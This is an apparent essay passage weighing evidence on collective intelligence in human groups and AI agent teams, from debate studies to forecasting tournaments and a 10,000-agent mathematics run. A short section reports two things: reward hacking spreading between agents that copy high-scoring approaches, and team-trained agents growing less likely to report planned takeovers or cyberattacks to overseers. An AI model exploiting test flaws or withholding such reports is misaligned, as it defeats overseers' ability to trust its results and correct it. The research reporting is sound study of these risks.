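Other systems use software to connect many people. Louis Rosenberg, an engineer, developed two of the best-known methods and sells them through his company, Unanimous AI. In the first, which he calls swarm intelligence, everyone in a group pulls a marker on a shared screen towards the answer they prefer, and adjusts as the marker moves. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues tested it on small groups of radiologists looking for pneumonia (*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, 2019). The groups were more accurate than individual radiologists. A combination of the groups and a diagnostic AI was more accurate than either alone, which is evidence of synergy, although Rosenberg had a commercial interest in the result.

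His second method lets a large crowd hold a conversation. The software splits the crowd into small discussion groups, and an AI agent in each group passes on points from the others. This resembles the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's virus game. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave an intelligence test to groups of about 35 people. The groups answered about 80% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of about 46% for people who took the test alone, a difference they put at 28 IQ points. However, a simple vote among 35 people would very probably beat the average person too, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the conversation. The word "superintelligence" in the title is also much stronger than the test can support, because many individuals can solve the puzzles alone. Tests of both methods by researchers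 with no stake in the company would be more convincing.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind to help people agree and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members choose one of the drafts with the best predicted support and criticise it, and the system then writes a revised version. Participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together.

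The preference is modest, but a machine can mediate in thousands of groups at once, which would be expensive with human mediators. The experiments measured support for a statement, not whether it was true or would lead to good policy. Growing agreement is not a sign of accuracy, as Lorenz and colleagues found with their students' estimates.

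## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can run comparisons with AI agents that they could not run with people. They can start a hundred identical agents on one problem, let them exchange messages or keep them apart, and then repeat the experiment with agents that remember nothing of the first attempt. But a team of ten agents does about ten times as much computing as one agent, so it will often score higher even if its members never communicate. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers have to give the single agent the same amount of computing as the team.

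Without a team, researchers can use that budget to run one agent for longer, or to run many agents separately and put their answers to a vote. If a program can score the answers reliably, the strongest alternative to a team is usually best-of-N, which means making N independent attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. Researchers may measure the budget in agents, calls to the model, hours, dollars or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and a comparison that is fair by one measure can be quite unfair by another.

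### Debate and fixed roles

Much of the early research on agent teams used debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of debate and similar methods. In 123 comparisons, the team had beaten a model that answered only once. In 53 of these, the team no longer did better when the single model could also answer several times and combine its answers. On average, the teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that had several attempts or a matched budget.

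A 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues tested debate between copies of the same model, across 14 combinations of model and test. A single copy was right 67.0% of the time, and five copies were right 71.5% of the time after debating. A simple vote on the answers those five copies gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more computing and made the result about three points worse.

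Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how debate can lower accuracy. Suppose in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability *u*, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability *v*. If a share *p* of the agents are right at the start, that share changes by *(1 − p)u − pv*, so debate lowers accuracy whenever *p* is greater than *u/(u + v)*. With *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.2, the threshold is 60%. In one round, a team with 50% of its agents right would rise to 55%, while a team with 70% right would fall to 65%. The model explains how the same kind of discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones, but it ignores the size of the majority, which probably affects how often real agents switch.

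Yubin Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). Depending on the task, coordination greatly improved or greatly worsened performance. On tasks that involve using tools, it stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems. Better agents leave fewer mistakes for a team to correct, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

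If every agent in a discussion has the same question and no other source of information, no message can contain evidence that wasn't already in the question. Discussion may still prompt the agents to think more, but so would other uses of the same computing. Agents that hold different evidence could in principle gain more from talking. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a decision among debating agents, they did worse than random guessing among the four options, even though they had all the evidence between them.

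A common alternative to debate is to give each agent a role. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a team in which a planner set goals, an executor chose every action, and a critic intervened when the executor got stuck. All three were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The main test was 134 simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. The researchers used automated searches to improve the instructions for the team and for a single agent, and allowed each search the same number of calls to the model. The team then completed 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. When the team's search got two to three times as much computing as the single agent's, both completed 73.9%.

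Only the searches had equal budgets. In the first comparison, the team used 1.8 times as many calls on each test task and still did not pull ahead. With 134 tasks, the result is compatible with a true lead of about seven points for the team, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good. But the search ended with blank instructions for both the planner and the critic, which suggests that they did little to help this model. Only the executor could act, while the planner and critic could only comment.

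### Teams that share results as they work

Teams have done much better when their members can test ideas separately and pass on what works. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, gave identical agents the same task and a shared folder, with no roles and no manager. They told each agent to choose a different approach, post its results with evidence, and adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

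The researchers first used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules and goals a player has to work out by playing. A team counted as solving a game if any member cleared every level. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The difference came from four of the 25 games, and neither side ever solved the other 21.

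| Game | One agent | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 9.4% | 39.9% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1.6% | 7.8% | 15% |

LP85 is the best evidence that a team can solve a problem that a single agent can't. None of 64 single agents solved it, but 13 of 20 teams did. Even if a single agent's real chance of success were 4.6%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

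Park and colleagues also calculate that it would take 33 independent agents to match the average score of a team of five. That number is much less certain, because it depends heavily on AR25 and SB26, two games that were each solved by only one agent in 64. The 33 agents would also succeed at different games than the team, doing better on those two and probably still failing at LP85.

Every agent in these comparisons had the same number of moves, but a team of five produced about 24 million tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. The teams still did better for the number of tokens they used, since the independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team to reach its final score. On two games, LP85 and SB26, the researchers also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, and it did far worse than a team of five with the same total. When they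 instead divided one agent's moves among a team of five, the team did worse than the single agent, presumably because no member could explore enough to find anything worth sharing. The researchers chose these two games because teams did well on them, so a longer run might help a single agent more on other games.

The team's ability was new for that model, but Park and colleagues note that more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, now succeed easily on the same games.

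In another task, teams of three agents had to write a program that packs irregular pieces, made of squares like those in Tetris, into the smallest possible rectangle. In one three-hour run, an agent proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow to benefit. A teammate read the description, wrote a faster version, and made it try every orientation of each piece. The third agent then counted contact with the walls as well. The team's final program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average. The best of 60 agents working alone reached 88.3%, and the best earlier result was 89.4%. The 20 teams also had 60 agents in total, and every agent in both groups worked for three hours.

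In the longest experiment, the agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. Late in the run, one agent's version had fallen behind the shared best. The agent combined part of it with a teammate's design, and the result became the new best. Best-of-N keeps only the best attempt, so it would have discarded the useful part of that version.

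This is much like the relay in the Hong–Page model, with a scoring program to show the agents which changes were improvements.

### Why many small teams can beat one large team

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared putting every available agent into one team with running many small teams separately and keeping the best team's result. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, and worked on 12 tasks that a program could score, from writing fast code for graphics chips to putting mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and the members of a team shared a forum.

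The researchers explain their results with a simple model of best-of-N. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected best of *N* attempts is then

*V = μ + σ a_N*

where *a_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For large *N* it grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), so each further attempt adds less and less. If every attempt takes a team of *k* agents, a budget of *B* agents pays for only *B/k* attempts. Because *a_N* grows so slowly, a team can afford to make far fewer attempts if its mean score is high enough.

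One task was to write a program that classifies the items in a network. A hundred agents can make a hundred attempts working alone or ten attempts working in teams of ten.

| | One agent | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, *μ* | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation, *σ* | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Number of attempts, *N* | 100 | 10 |
| Expected maximum, *a_N* | 2.51 | 1.54 |
| Predicted best score | 81.7 | 92.1 |

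Choosing the best of a hundred attempts adds 29.6 points to a single agent's mean score, while choosing the best of ten adds 13.1 points to a team's. The teams' mean is 26.9 points higher to begin with, which more than offsets this 16.5-point difference. The model predicts that the teams' best score will be 12.7% higher than the single agents' best, and the measured difference was 17.0%.

That is a fairly good prediction, although the measurement is not very precise. Only ten or eleven teams ran on each task, so the measured "best of ten teams" is close to a single observation. The model correctly predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It was least reliable where the scores were far from a normal distribution, for example because many were just below a ceiling.

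Comparing one team with ten independent agents is a more direct test of teamwork, since both use ten agents for 12 hours. On the classification task, one team scored 79.0 on average and the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Teams did better on eight of the 12 tasks. With a hundred agents, teams of ten beat independent agents on ten tasks, and their average advantage over all 12 was 27%. That average falls to about 12% without one mathematical task, at which single agents nearly always did badly. On that task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.0.

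Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of the tasks 100 independent agents also beat it. The best-of-N model accounts for part of this. A single team makes one attempt, so *a_N* is 0 and its expected score is its mean. On the classification task, a team of 100 would need a mean of 92.1 to match the predicted best score of the ten small teams.

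A large enough team might have such a mean if scores kept rising with size, but scores fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. The researchers suggest that copying caused the fall. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads progress quickly in a small team, but it can leave everyone in a large team working on the same idea, as happened in the fully connected human groups in Derex and Boyd's virus game. The forum software may also be partly responsible, because in the largest teams its index listed only the newest and unread posts. The researchers ran each large team only one to five times, so the size at which adding agents starts to lower scores is uncertain.

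### Better results or faster ones

More agents may bring a result sooner without making it any better. The newsletter Understanding AI describes tests of teams of up to 100 agents, which Anthropic reported in the system card, or evaluation report, for Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain, and gains beyond that were much smaller. After two hours a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. OpenAI, which ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, hasn't tested whether 1,000 would have done nearly as well.

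Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compared speed at equal budgets in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents are copies of the same model, and training rewarded them jointly for the result. With eight specialists, the organisation scored 39.0% on a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the model working alone. The organisation did better than the single agent on 12 of 16 tests, but its average advantage was only 3.6 points.

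Most of this gain came from extra computing. When a single agent could write as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight independent agents with a method for selecting the best answer reached similar scores. But the researchers calculated that the organisation took about a third of the time the single agent needed and just over half the time the independent agents needed. The gains were largest on office-type work that specialists could divide between them, and the organisation didn't help on coding tests.

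Teams don't always save time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 existing programs, each from its manual and a working copy whose code they couldn't see. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol divided the job among four or five workers. The teams wrote better programs than a solo agent but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. They were slowest when the lead had to wait for its workers.

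Because the budgets were so different, these results can't show whether several solo attempts would have done as well for the same money. They are more useful as evidence of which stages of a job benefit from extra agents. A team whose workers only explored the program before anyone wrote code, leaving the rest to the lead, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Cheaper models were good enough for exploring, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead would have done alone. On a different test that supplied an outline of each program, there was less to explore, and workers were most useful for writing code.

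The scores that companies publish for teams of agents often leave it unclear whether teamwork caused the improvement. R&D World (2026) lists results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents, which is 44% fewer failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. Without knowing the budget for each setup, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement one agent could have achieved by searching for longer.

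### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the agents could check their progress. The agents that packed shapes had a program that scored each attempt, while agents in a debate usually have only each other's opinions. Park and colleagues also tried Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks whose feedback may not show which of two partial solutions is better. On these tasks, a team of two did better than one agent but no better than two independent agents. The students in Blanchard and colleagues' experiment likewise gained most from a partner on questions whose answers they could check. This limits how widely the favourable results apply, because a program can measure how fast code runs but not whether a company's strategy is wise.

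The tasks also differ in whether the agents can discover new facts. Every move in an unfamiliar game reveals something about its rules, so one agent's message can contain evidence that no other agent has. In a debate about an exam question, the agents all start with the same facts and learn no new ones.

How much a single agent gains from more time also varies. On the network classification task, Wang and colleagues doubled an agent's working time from six hours to 12, which raised its mean score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for six hours used the same total working time and raised the mean by 5.4 points. Avalon-M1, by contrast, recovered most of the organisation's gain just by thinking for longer. A team therefore looks much better when compared with an agent that has stopped making progress than with one that can still use the extra time.

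With a stronger model, teamwork seems to help mainly on harder problems. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a better model, single agents soon reached the top score on the easy ones, so teams could add little. Teams were clearly ahead on tasks that were still hard for the model. This agrees with Yubin Kim and colleagues' finding that the gains from teamwork shrink as the single agent improves, but it also suggests that they return when the problems get harder.

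Models also need to be able to work in a group, and many can't. The organisation software that raised Avalon-M1's scores lowered those of two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each on 12 of 16 tests. Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, has said that messages from other agents disrupted earlier reasoning models because OpenAI had trained them to think alone. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models together with other agents. Experiments on models without such training, including most work on debate, may therefore underestimate what newer teams can do.

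It is less clear whether a team needs a manager. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work, and on three tasks the managed teams did worse than independent agents. On one of these, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. But Avalon-M1's organisations became more hierarchical during training, and on software projects the share of specialists with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. Communication may explain the difference, because workers in the managed teams could share findings only through the manager, whereas Avalon-M1's specialists could message each other directly and read each other's work.

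### Debate inside a single model

Single models may also be hard to beat because some already generate a kind of debate. Junsol Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before they answer. Compared with the output of ordinary models, this text more often included questions that the model then answered, changes of perspective, and conflicting views that were then reconciled. The researchers call this a "society of thought" and argue that it partly explains why reasoning models are more accurate.

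The transcripts alone can't establish causation, since debate-like text could be a by-product of better reasoning. To test for it, the researchers changed a model's internal activity directly. When they strengthened a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, the model's accuracy roughly doubled on puzzles that involved combining numbers to reach a target. In a separate experiment, they trained models with rewards only for correct answers, and conversational reasoning still became more common. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster during this training than models first trained on monologues.

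These interventions are good evidence that something connected with conversational reasoning improves accuracy. They are weaker evidence that disagreement between viewpoints is the cause, because strengthening the same pattern may also make a model check its work more often. An internal debate lacks some advantages of a team, because its voices can't work in parallel and they all share one model's blind spots.

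### How cheating could spread

Copying could spread bad ideas through a team as well as good ones. For example, it could spread reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Park and colleagues told their agents to adopt a teammate's approach after seeing a clearly better result. An agent following this rule could copy a hack as readily as a real improvement, because both raise the score.

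Keeping agents apart would prevent this copying but wouldn't make the final result safe, because best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer even if it is a cheat. If each of 100 independent agents has a 1% chance of finding a cheat that the scoring program rewards, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and its answer may well be selected. Communication adds the risk that the agents best placed to notice a cheat will copy it. The scoring program makes teams effective, but a flaw in it can lead agents to share a cheat as if it were a breakthrough.

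Training agents as a team may also make them less likely to report problems to people. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three simulated scenarios at different stages of its training. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. But as training went on, the agents became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to human overseers. In the falsification scenario, reporting fell during training and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they haven't yet tested whether rewarding it would help.

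## What large collectives have done in practice

The experiments described so far involved groups of at most a few dozen people or about a hundred AI agents. Much larger collectives have worked on real problems, and some of their results are more impressive than anything from a laboratory. But hardly anyone repeats such a project with fewer participants, or with the same participants working alone, so it is hard to tell how much the collective added.

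### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted an online chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who wanted to play against him. More than 50,000 people joined the opposing team, called the World, which chose its moves by vote. Each side had 24 hours per move. Four young players recommended moves to the World, and participants argued about them on a public forum, where Kasparov could read their plans. He won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close for much of that time, and he said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

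Very few of the voters could have held out this long against Kasparov on their own. Voting alone doesn't explain how they lasted. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's old rival, beat an online crowd in 32 moves. That crowd voted too, but it had only minutes for each move and no organised discussion. The 1999 team had more time and a forum, so the two games can't show which of these mattered more.

The World also relied heavily on Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. She coordinated much of the analysis, drawing on chess programs and the work of other strong players, including grandmasters. Voters followed her recommendations for most of the game, and when her advice on a critical late move didn't reach them in time, they chose a weaker move. The game may therefore show what 50,000 people can do, or what one good coordinator can do with a few dozen serious analysts. A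 second game between Kasparov and a small team under Krush, with the same time and programs, could have distinguished between these explanations.

### The Polymath project

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a problem together by posting small ideas as soon as they had them. He proposed looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved in 1991 with advanced methods. The theorem implies that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line. Within about six weeks the group had found an elementary proof, and some 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments. They published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

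The contributors included Gowers and Terence Tao, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nobody knows how long either would have needed to prove the theorem alone. The contributors also knew from the start that the theorem was true, which made searching for a proof easier than it would have been for an open problem.

Work on the gaps between prime numbers allows a rough comparison between individuals and a group. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. A later Polymath project reduced this bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and the project used his method to reach 246. Here individuals made the two main breakthroughs, while the group was very good at improvements that many people could work on at once. This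 is only one case, and several other Polymath projects stalled, so the famous successes give too favourable a picture of the method.

### Forecasting crowds

The best records of collective performance come from forecasting, because every question eventually has an answer, so the crowd's forecast can be scored alongside its members' forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Websites such as Metaculus instead ask people for probabilities and combine them, usually by taking the median.

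Some people are much better at forecasting than others. The Good Judgment Project, a research programme that began in 2011, called its most accurate participants superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports in *Not So Fast* that its randomised trials found teams consistently more accurate than individuals. These trials are better evidence for teamwork than most real-world cases, because chance determined who worked in a team.

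In forecasting, AI systems have roughly caught up with small teams of experts. Since 2024 Metaculus has compared ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of AI forecasting bots. It combines each team's forecasts into one, mostly by taking the median. A negative score in the table means the Pros were more accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
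|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten individual Pros still beat every individual bot that summer.

These tournaments also show that large teams of bots can forecast worse than small teams of the best ones. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. The gain from combining a few bots could be due to chance, but bigger teams were clearly worse. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.3, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Metaculus chose the best bots by their results on other questions, so hindsight doesn't explain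 the difference.

A second comparison uses ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the median of superforecasters' forecasts. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts about later events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The objection is sound. The median pools forecasts made mostly independently, so the test doesn't show how AI would do against a team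 of superforecasters who discuss each question and keep updating.

Some of the AI systems' accuracy may also come from human crowds. Half of the overall score depends on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. A system that repeats the market price relies on the traders' judgement. *The copier line* also reports that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions, but counts as much as their score on 521 questions drawn from data series.

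In September 2026, AI systems also came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the ranking compares the AI systems with individual entrants, not with the entrants' combined forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, remain harder for AI.

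Many of the successful AI forecasters are small collectives. The leading system on ForecastBench, made by Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that, among the bot makers surveyed from one tournament, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. In two small tests, giving one model several personalities had little or no benefit, which is weak evidence against Singer and Garzino Demo's suggestion that instructions alone can supply useful diversity.

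Purely human crowds are also becoming harder to find for comparison with AI. Forecasters use AI for research, and AI companies trade on prediction markets. One of them, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from the market price. As such trading grows, people and technology jointly produce market prices, so the accuracy of those prices is weaker evidence of what people can do together.

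### The Navier–Stokes solution

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. For some 90 years mathematicians hadn't known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can, even in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force.

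OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also assigned some easier problems.
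2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction within a fluid. They proved that a flow can break down under these equations even without an outside force.
3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Agents could send messages within their own group, and the researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.
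5. A group of about 10,000 agents, which had received insights in this way, found the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.
6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of their writing was therefore probably individual work, although a short message can still contain a decisive idea. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the computing cost several million dollars. Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be about $6.5 million.

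The agents solved a problem that generations of mathematicians had not, but they started from what those mathematicians had learned, which they could read in a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. The combined force in their construction wasn't smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize problem, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

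Two experts using AI came fairly close without 10,000 agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using various companies' models, and their progress had prompted the rumours. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. They also reported an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. But they had worked for most of a year with different models, so their results don't show how a small team would have done with OpenAI's new one.

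There is also a dispute about whether the two efforts were independent. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### What 10,000 agents contributed

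Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that he "wouldn't even attribute 10%" of the success to the multi-agent approach, and that the main cause was a very powerful model. Brown has no obvious reason to play down his own field, although OpenAI benefits from the impression that its model is exceptional.

It is hard to say what 10% of the credit means here. If the solution needed both a strong model and a large team, removing either would have prevented it, so the credit cannot be split by percentage. Researchers could test more definite questions with other runs. One agent with the same total budget would show whether a team was needed, 10,000 agents unable to communicate would show whether the messages mattered, and a team of 1,000 would show whether the team's size mattered. OpenAI ran none of these, and Brown said the company had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary.

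Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. If the work could be divided perfectly, 1,000 agents would have needed about 37 days and 100 agents about a year. The real times would probably have been shorter, because the group didn't necessarily have 10,000 agents throughout and large teams usually waste some effort. But even if the team added only speed, few people would wait decades for one agent to finish. A single agent might also never have finished, since in Park and colleagues' experiments teams solved a game that no single agent solved.

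The Euler result is in some ways better evidence for what a team can do, because it took only about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months of continuous work for one agent. This makes it more plausible that a few hundred agents could have solved Navier–Stokes within a reasonable time, although that problem is harder and may have needed a wider search.

People, not the agents, selected the problems, noticed what the Euler solution implied, moved the agents and carried ideas between groups. The arrangement resembled the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's virus game. No run started with every agent in one group, so it is unknown whether the separation helped.

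### Moltbook and the Superminds Test

The agents on Moltbook had no such direction. The site, which resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026 to AI agents running on people's own computers. In its first days, when it had tens of thousands of agents, Clark compared it in *Into the mist* to a Wright brothers demonstration, because earlier experiments had brought together only tens or hundreds. The site soon had more than two million agents.

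*Superminds Test* examined whether this society could do better than its best member. The researchers posted three kinds of problem from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents, and didn't steer the discussions that followed. The first and hardest kind was questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The second was school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. For the third, agents only had to read the latest number in a thread and post the next one.

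| Problem | Number of posts | Posts with no reply | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were right |

On the full set of exam questions, the discussions reached the right answer 0.14% of the time, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. The gap comes almost entirely from questions that got no replies. On the 35 questions that got comments, GPT-5.2 was right five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven times, and the discussions three times. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance.

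Reading the discussions did not reliably help other models either. When the researchers removed explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models, three did better, five did worse and one did the same. About three quarters of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant. Across the site, even popular posts rarely led to more than one round of replies.

The results are only weak evidence of what the agents on Moltbook could do together if they tried, because they could ignore the posts, whereas the single models were instructed to answer. Most people on a general social network would probably ignore an exam question too. The arithmetic results suggest that the agents could combine information when they tried. In a fairer test, researchers would directly ask a group of agents to work on the same questions and give them a reason to finish.

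Other agents have cooperated much more readily. In July 2026, agents involved in a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face organised themselves into teams without being instructed to, according to Understanding AI.

Agents with a shared purpose have also kept a research community going for months. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on the platform alphaXiv, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents criticised each other's plans, reran experiments and withdrew mistaken claims. One laboratory started a journal that agents wrote, edited and reviewed. People set the general directions and budgets.

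In a blind comparison, two AI judges scored 202 of these studies and a set of recent human papers out of ten. The agents' work averaged higher on experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00) and on keeping claims within the evidence (9.32 against 7.23). Human papers were slightly ahead on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and importance (7.34 against 7.04). AI judges may favour the way AI systems write. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the result came from the community rather than the ability of its members. Testing that would require the same agents to write papers without reviews or messages from one another.

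## Long-run records of growing collective ability

Most of the projects described so far lasted a few months or less. The claim that humanity as a whole has become more intelligent rests on much longer records, some of which go back to before people farmed.

Bostrom makes this claim in his 2014 book. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a web page that closely follows the book, lists the causes he gives: language, which is the most important, writing and printing, a larger and denser population, better ways of organising people, better standards for judging evidence, and the build-up of institutions. *The Intelligent Society*, a chapter in a scholarly book on collective intelligence, tells a similar history and emphasises stored knowledge. It argues that printing allowed stigmergic problem solving on a new scale. In stigmergy, people build on traces left by others, so they can cooperate without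 meeting.

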